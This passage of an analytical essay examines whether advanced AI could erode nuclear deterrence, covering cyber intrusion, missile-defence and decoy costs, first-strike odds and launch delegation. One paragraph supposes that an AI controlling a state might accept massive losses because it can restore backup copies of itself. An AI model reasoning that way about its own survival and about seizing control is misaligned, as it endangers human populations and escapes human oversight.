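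Nuclear weapons themselves offer few openings for a cyberattack. Goldstein and Salib note that they are not networked, and that the first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment. The systems around them are becoming more digital, though, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes this as a vulnerability that the US government has known about for decades but has not resolved. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks that most nuclear states have some ability to penetrate a rival's command systems, but that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated".

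Lindsay wrote that before AI became good at finding software flaws. By November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). If nuclear networks have a similar backlog, a state with the best AI might find a way in long before the defender closed it.

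The same technology also helps the defender. Anthropic described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how its Claude model wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying a single operating-system kernel by hand once took 20 person-years. Such a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, however clever the attacker, but it covers only the properties someone chose to specify and doesn't protect against faulty hardware or a bribed technician.

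Neither record applies directly to nuclear command systems. Most of the evidence comes from open-source code, which anyone can inspect, whereas an attacker would have to steal a copy of a classified system or guess at its design. The defender can examine its own code at leisure if it has capable AI and is willing to give that AI access to its most secret software. A lagging state with old systems might lack both the tools and the time.

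Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks newly found flaws could be used to confuse or delay the people who rely on it. A 20-minute delay could give an attacker enough time to destroy the silos, but it wouldn't matter to a submarine commander who can wait for days. Cyberattacks are therefore most dangerous to forces that have to fire quickly, which strengthens the case against relying on silos.

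### Why missile defence favours the retaliating side

The last way to prevent retaliation is to shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the shots succeed or fail independently, four shots at one warhead would stop it about 96% of the time. At four shots each, the whole force could engage 11 warheads, with roughly a 63% chance of stopping them all. Novelly (2026) reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that a replacement interceptor passed two important tests in 2026, after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months.

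Decoys make these numbers much worse. Above the atmosphere, no air slows a light decoy balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each warhead came with nine convincing decoys, 44 interceptors could cover only one real warhead. AI might learn to distinguish decoys from warheads by small differences in heat or movement, but as Winter-Levy notes, it would need reliable data on the rival's decoys. The rival can hide its tests or stage misleading ones.

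The obvious solution is to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. That leaves three to five minutes, so the interceptors have to be in orbit nearby. President Trump's Golden Dome programme includes interceptors of this kind. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimate is based on the office's own illustrative design, because the Pentagon hasn't published a full one. The administration's figure is $185 billion, and Congress had approved about $24 billion by May 2026, according to KTVU's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects* (2026).

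Most of the money would go on 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space* quotes the budget office's explanation that satellites in low orbit move constantly, so nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Firing two interceptors at each of the ten missiles requires 20 in range, which means 390 must be in orbit for every one that can fire. Air resistance also brings them down after about five years, so the country would have to buy about 30,000 over two decades.

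The American Physical Society's estimates are less favourable still. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports the Society's figure of at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors for each modern solid-fuel missile, which burns out sooner than older types. Wilkins multiplies this by about 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to reach 1.2 million interceptors. That total is too high, because missiles launched at different times, or from opposite ends of Asia, would not all need their own 1,600. But the retaliating side can fire its missiles together from one region, and then most of the interceptors are useless. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) rejects the programme on both grounds.

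### Could AI reverse the economics?

Pimpale, who also wrote the AI Frontiers article about $100,000 interceptors and $1 million missiles, makes the strongest case that these costs could stop mattering. The interceptor in that example starts at $10 million, so the argument depends on the price falling a hundredfold and on the rival not adapting.

Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller fall in costs than the hundredfold one assumed in the article's example. At two American launch companies, research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales another 21% to 22%, and building and operating rockets the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale replies that purchased parts contain intellectual labour too. A star tracker, a sensor that shows which way a satellite is facing,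 can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Counting such savings, a tenfold reduction is believable, and that is the scale Pimpale forecasts earlier in the article.

Mass production could lower interceptor prices further, so very cheap interceptors can't be ruled out. Fetter and Sankaran report that an Iridium communications satellite cost about $50 million around 2000, while a far more capable Starlink satellite costs about $250,000, a 200-fold fall that happened without AI doing the engineering. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Pentagon awards contract in race to field cheaper interceptors, missiles* that the Pentagon has hired a company to help develop a ballistic-missile interceptor for under $750,000 a shot, though this seems to be for shorter-range defence of the Patriot type.

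Even if they arrive, the ratio still depends on how many interceptors each missile requires. The table assumes ground-based interceptors, a $1 million missile with one warhead, and decoys that cost almost nothing.

| Price of interceptor | Shots at each object | Decoys | Cost of stopping one missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 0 | $10 million |
| $1 million | 4 | 0 | $4 million |
| $100,000 | 1 | 0 | $100,000 |
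| $100,000 | 4 | 0 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | 4 | 2 | $1.2 million |
| $100,000 | 4 | 9 | $4 million |

Two good decoys are enough to cancel out a hundredfold cut in the price of interceptors. Accuracy matters as much as price. If AI raised the interceptor's hit rate from 55% to 95%, one shot at each object would be enough, and the rival would need nine decoys to break even. The reversal therefore depends on whether AI can recognise decoys, which is limited more by what the sensors can detect than by money.

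Orbiting interceptors avoid the decoys, but many are needed because most are out of range of a launch at any moment. On the budget office's design, stopping one more missile takes about 3,000 interceptors over 20 years. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $300 million to stop a $1 million missile. That price is also doubtful, because at the $500 per kilogram the budget office assumes for future launches, $100,000 would pay to launch 200 kg and leave nothing to build the interceptor.

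But a much richer attacker might accept a bad ratio. Pimpale proposes about 100,000 orbiting interceptors. By the two estimates above, these could engage roughly 60 to 130 missiles at once, while a single Chinese, Russian or American submarine carries 12 to 20. At the currently projected $22 million each, the interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion every five years, or $440 billion a year. A tenfold saving would reduce that to about $44 billion a year, which the United States could afford. Such a system could not stop Russia's full force, but it might well stop what was left after a first strike, especially if the surviving missiles were fired at different times.

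The rival's best reply would be to add missiles. Each extra missile it could fire in the same salvo would force the attacker to spend another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion every five years, even after the tenfold saving. The rival's own costs would probably fall too. Pimpale puts the American lead in AI at about seven months, and with a lag that short, China would achieve similar savings while the constellation was still being built. Russia has no comparable AI industry, so it is less likely to achieve those savings, but it already has a large arsenal and would need to add only enough missiles to saturate the defence. It is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile interceptors could not stop.

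## How certain an attacker must be and how fast a defender can adapt

Physical limits, decoys and the cost of interceptors all make an attacker less likely to succeed, but they don't make success impossible. The attacker also has to destroy every target at about the same time, and it could be very likely to destroy any one of them and still be unlikely to destroy them all.

### The odds of destroying everything

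Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. At 99% per submarine, it rises to 90%. If the attacker must also destroy 100 mobile launchers, at 99% each, the chance of destroying all 110 targets falls to 33%. To get back to 90%, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each target.

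This calculation may well overstate the defender's chances, because failures across targets could be correlated. An attacker might use the same software to find every submarine and truck, and that software would either work against the defender's concealment or not. If all 110 attacks succeeded or failed together, the chance of complete success would be 99% instead of 33%. An average of 1.1 targets would survive in both cases, but with independent failures the attacker would often miss one or two, while with perfect correlation it would miss either none or all 110.

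Most real plans would fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker's method is flawed and every target escapes, and that otherwise the attacker has a 99.9% chance against each target. It would then have an 81% chance of complete success, even though its chance against any single target is only about 90%. If failures were independent, a 90% chance against each target would give it roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of complete success.

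A long list of targets protects a defender much less if one breakthrough can expose them all, and variety then protects it more. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate. They say the United States has already developed, but chosen not to deploy, options that don't share the weaknesses of its present forces. They think that with constant innovation it could probably always keep the ability to respond with unacceptable consequences.

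### When the gamble pays

An attacker doesn't need certainty if the prize is large enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for this. Tan's subject is the race to build AGI, and the formula describes a nuclear standoff for contrast. Let *p* be the chance that a first strike succeeds, *V* the value of the prize, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. If waiting is worth nothing either way, striking pays only when

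*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

The table sets *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, in arbitrary units.

| Chance of complete success | Prize needed for a strike to pay |
|---|---|
| 33% | 206 |
| 60% | 68 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 |

Deterrence weakens gradually as an attacker becomes more confident of success. An attacker who is 33% confident needs the gain from attacking to be worth twice the damage that retaliation would do. At 90% confidence, the gain has to be worth about an eighth of that damage, and at 99%, only a fiftieth. AI could therefore weaken deterrence considerably without making an attacker certain of success.

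The exact numbers depend on two assumptions. Tan assumes that leaders are neutral about risk, so that a 1% chance of losing 100 is no worse than a certain loss of 1. Few leaders would think about their own capital city this way, so for most the real threshold is probably higher. The second assumption is that waiting is worth zero, which is not always true. A leader who sees a 10% chance that the rival will strike first and do damage of 100 expects to lose 10 by waiting. Subtracting that 10 from the formula's numerator cuts the threshold at 90% from 12.2 to 1.1.

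### Two cities or twenty

The formula uses a single value for *D*, as if one surviving submarine would do as much harm as an intact arsenal. Nuclear strategists have long argued over whether this assumption is roughly true, and Winter-Levy summarised the dispute for 80,000 Hours. The assured-destruction view, which is dominant among academics, holds that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. On this view, being able to destroy 90% of a rival's arsenal is almost worthless, and trying to acquire that ability is dangerous.

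The US government has long held the damage-limitation view that there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Supporters of this view add that American threats to escalate are more believable if an enemy thinks the United States could limit the damage. Limiting the damage means a smaller *D* in Tan's formula. If losing twenty cities counts as 100 and losing two counts as 10, the prize needed at a 33% chance of complete success drops from 206 to 23.

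How certain a leader must be before striking first depends on what the leader expects to happen without a strike. In a quiet year, the choice is between losing two cities and losing none, and it is hard to think of a gain that would justify the loss. A leader who is convinced that nuclear war is about to begin is choosing between losing two cities and losing twenty. Partial success is therefore worth most in a crisis. But a strike is also least likely to work then, because missile trucks and submarines have left their bases and are hardest to destroy.

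### Doubt, overconfidence and the American monopoly

In practice no leader would know *p*. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, an attacker would need about 300 realistic trials without a single failure. It could gather some of this evidence in secret, for example by predicting where submarines were and checking the predictions when the submarines returned to port. But it could not test the simultaneous attack itself, and a defender can keep its best decoys and jammers out of use until a war starts. As Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, an attacker can't be certain where every weapon is unless it is certain it has seen through every countermeasure.

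Such doubts should make a careful leader hesitate, but leaders may not be careful. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. He cites an experiment in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid, because they missed events the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted the batteries' software too much.

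An overconfident leader might attack believing the odds of success were 99% when they were really 60%. If the rival's second-strike capability survived, the rival would probably retaliate, but deterrence would already have failed.

It is somewhat reassuring that the United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949 and did not attack. Winter-Levy attributes this to ethical and political constraints, saying that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a preemptive strike and did not want another war or the reputation of an aggressor. However, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948, so an attack was not certain to succeed.

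Pimpale mentions two later periods that make better tests. For a short time in the 1950s, the United States may have been able to disarm the Soviet Union. In 1983 a secret government study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. No president acted on either opportunity. The record is encouraging, but it comes from one democracy, which never had the near-certainty that some people expect AI to provide.

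### Attackers who would accept the losses

A more ruthless government might have behaved differently. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian regimes and states already at war may be more willing to lose a city or two. Suppose a ruler minds retaliation only a tenth as much as the leader in the table, so that *D* is 10. At a 90% chance of success, this ruler needs a prize of 2.2, nearly the same as the leader in the table needs at 99%. A ruler who cares less about losses can therefore accept a lower chance of success for a similar prize.

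An AI in control of a state might care even less about losses on its own side. It could keep copies of itself in many places and restore them after a war, so it might accept the destruction of nearly everything on its side if the enemy lost everything. Human rulers could also come to care less about such losses if machines did most of the work, because they would have less practical need to protect the population.

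A defender can respond by threatening whatever the attacker does value. Dictators generally want to stay alive and in power. An AI needs chip factories, power stations and data centres, which are large and hard to move. A backup copy is useless without a computer to run it on. A defender can therefore deter even a very ruthless attacker, though less reliably and only with more surviving weapons.

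### How long a window might stay open

The discussion so far has assumed fixed odds, but both sides would be working to change them. Winter-Levy thinks windows of vulnerability could open and close from year to year. He says the Cold War tracking of Soviet submarines was one such window, because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter and many had to pass through the narrow gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. He thinks this tracking never made a splendid first strike possible.

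Pimpale estimates that a state could gain the ability to disarm its rivals two to five years after achieving a sufficient lead in AI. Many defensive projects take much longer. Generous and colleagues note that the United States formally began building the first Columbia-class submarine, which will replace its current missile submarines, in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. If a defender needed a new submarine and started building it on the day its rival gained the lead, the submarine would arrive six to nine years too late.

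Some countermeasures are faster. A state can send more of its existing submarines to sea within weeks and can probably build dummy trucks within months. These measures might prevent a period of vulnerability if the defender knew it needed them.

A defender might not know that its forces have become vulnerable, because an attacker can quickly improve its analysis of existing intelligence, and the improvement is hard to detect. Satellites and orbiting interceptors take years to launch, and the defender can see them going up. Mobile launchers are therefore more likely than submarines in deep water to become suddenly vulnerable for a time, since their safety depends on the attacker's information going out of date.

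AI companies already conceal much of what would help a rival judge their progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. A foreign government would have to rely on its spies for the redacted evidence.

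### How much faster software helps

Pimpale sets the scenario in the mid-2030s, which now looks late. Pimpale assumes that AI models in 2026 can do one-hour tasks with 80% accuracy and will manage multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original data, and the update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

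METR's main measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, while Pimpale uses 80%. But if the length at 80% success also doubles every four months, Pimpale's one hour would grow to 24 hours, or three working days, in about 18 months. Models would then manage multi-day tasks by 2028, well before Pimpale projects.

This brings forward the date when the two to five years might begin, but it doesn't shorten them much. METR mostly measures software tasks, and AI models still do worse where nobody can check an answer quickly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Planning a disarming strike also takes a lot of judgement that can't be checked quickly, and planners get no feedback until the attack.

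Generous and colleagues argue that when solutions to a problem are easy to test, AI can try an enormous number of ideas and needs only one to work. They include finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among these problems. Testing may be easy for methods that analyse recordings a navy already has, but a new sensor would still need trials at sea.

Pimpale accepts the limit known as Amdahl's law, that speeding up one part of a job helps little once the other parts take up most of the time. For example, if a ten-year weapons programme spent five years on design and software and five on construction and testing, AI that made the first half ten times faster would cut the total to 5.5 years. Even if AI made that half instantaneous, the programme would still take five years. Automated factories could shorten the second half too, but someone would have to build them first. The limit applies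 to an attacker's satellites as much as to a defender's submarines, but hardly at all to software that runs on existing computers.

Armed forces are also slow to use what they have. Horowitz says Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loaders were ready, which probably hurt their army. He says a key obstacle to the American military adopting AI today is the difficulty of validating it in critical systems. Slow adoption hampers both sides, but a defender can take its simplest precautions without new technology. For example, a commander can order trucks into the forest without having to trust new software.

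### Does deterrence only buy time?

Even if all these delays are real, they may only postpone the result. Pimpale thinks a lagging state can protect itself for a while by building more silos, submarines and trucks, but that the leader will keep finding countermeasures faster than the lagging state can find new defences. Past arms races tended to end when both sides found them too expensive, and a state whose AI kept cutting its costs would have less reason to stop. On this view, a lagging state should use the time to build up its own AI, but a state with no AI industry can't use that time well.

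Pimpale's preferred solution is a treaty, but its terms would be harsh for the laggard because the leader would bargain based on the strength it expected to have later. The laggard might have to give up natural resources, access to its markets or claims in space. Its weapons would still deter an attack, but it would accept a permanently inferior position.

All this assumes that the lead keeps growing. Pimpale expects better AI to speed up AI research, but observes that technical secrets currently leak quickly between companies and that the American lead over China is still short. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Gottemoeller, a former chief American negotiator of the New START arms treaty, expected the major powers to stay close together. She predicted that sensors and data analysis would expose everyone's hidden forces at about the same time, in 20 or 25 years, with "risky asymmetries"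 along the way. Even then, she thought, hitting a large moving force in real time would be extraordinarily difficult.

The claim that deterrence only gains time is strongest for forces protected by the cost of finding or stopping them, since an attacker with a growing economic lead can increasingly afford that cost. It is weaker for submarines, because seawater limits detection no matter how rich the attacker is. Gaining a decade is also useful if a state needs that long to build its next submarine.

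### The price of adapting

A frightened state may protect its ability to retaliate in ways that make war more likely. Horowitz argues that states are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems when they have more confidence in their second-strike forces. He thinks governments that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea's and perhaps Pakistan's, may be more tempted by automation than the American government. If he is right, AI could do harm before it can find submarines, because a government may adopt risky automation if it merely believes its forces are in danger.

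Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Some of it is encouraging. Armed forces dislike giving up control of their weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear arms. Software that detected launches sooner could also give leaders more time to think. But he warns that if AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they can decide anything, and so adopt launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to fire.

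Delegating launch authority in this way exposes the defender to the same problem the attacker faces, which is that small chances of failure add up. Suppose 100 officers could each launch on their own authority, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of doing so by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 1% in any year and 26% over 30 years.

Faster decisions leave less time to catch errors. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. An officer with less time, or more trust in the system, might have passed the warning on. Winter-Levy adds that forces may communicate less for fear of interception, which also makes accidents more likely.

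A larger arsenal doesn't shorten anyone's decision time, but it can frighten the other side into building more too. Gottemoeller foresees a world in which every force is exposed and must stand on high alert, ready to fire before it is destroyed. Each side would then have more to fear from waiting, which in Tan's formula lowers the prize needed to justify a strike. Keeping more submarines at sea and building more decoys carry less of this risk, because they let a leader wait out a false alarm without losing the ability to retaliate.
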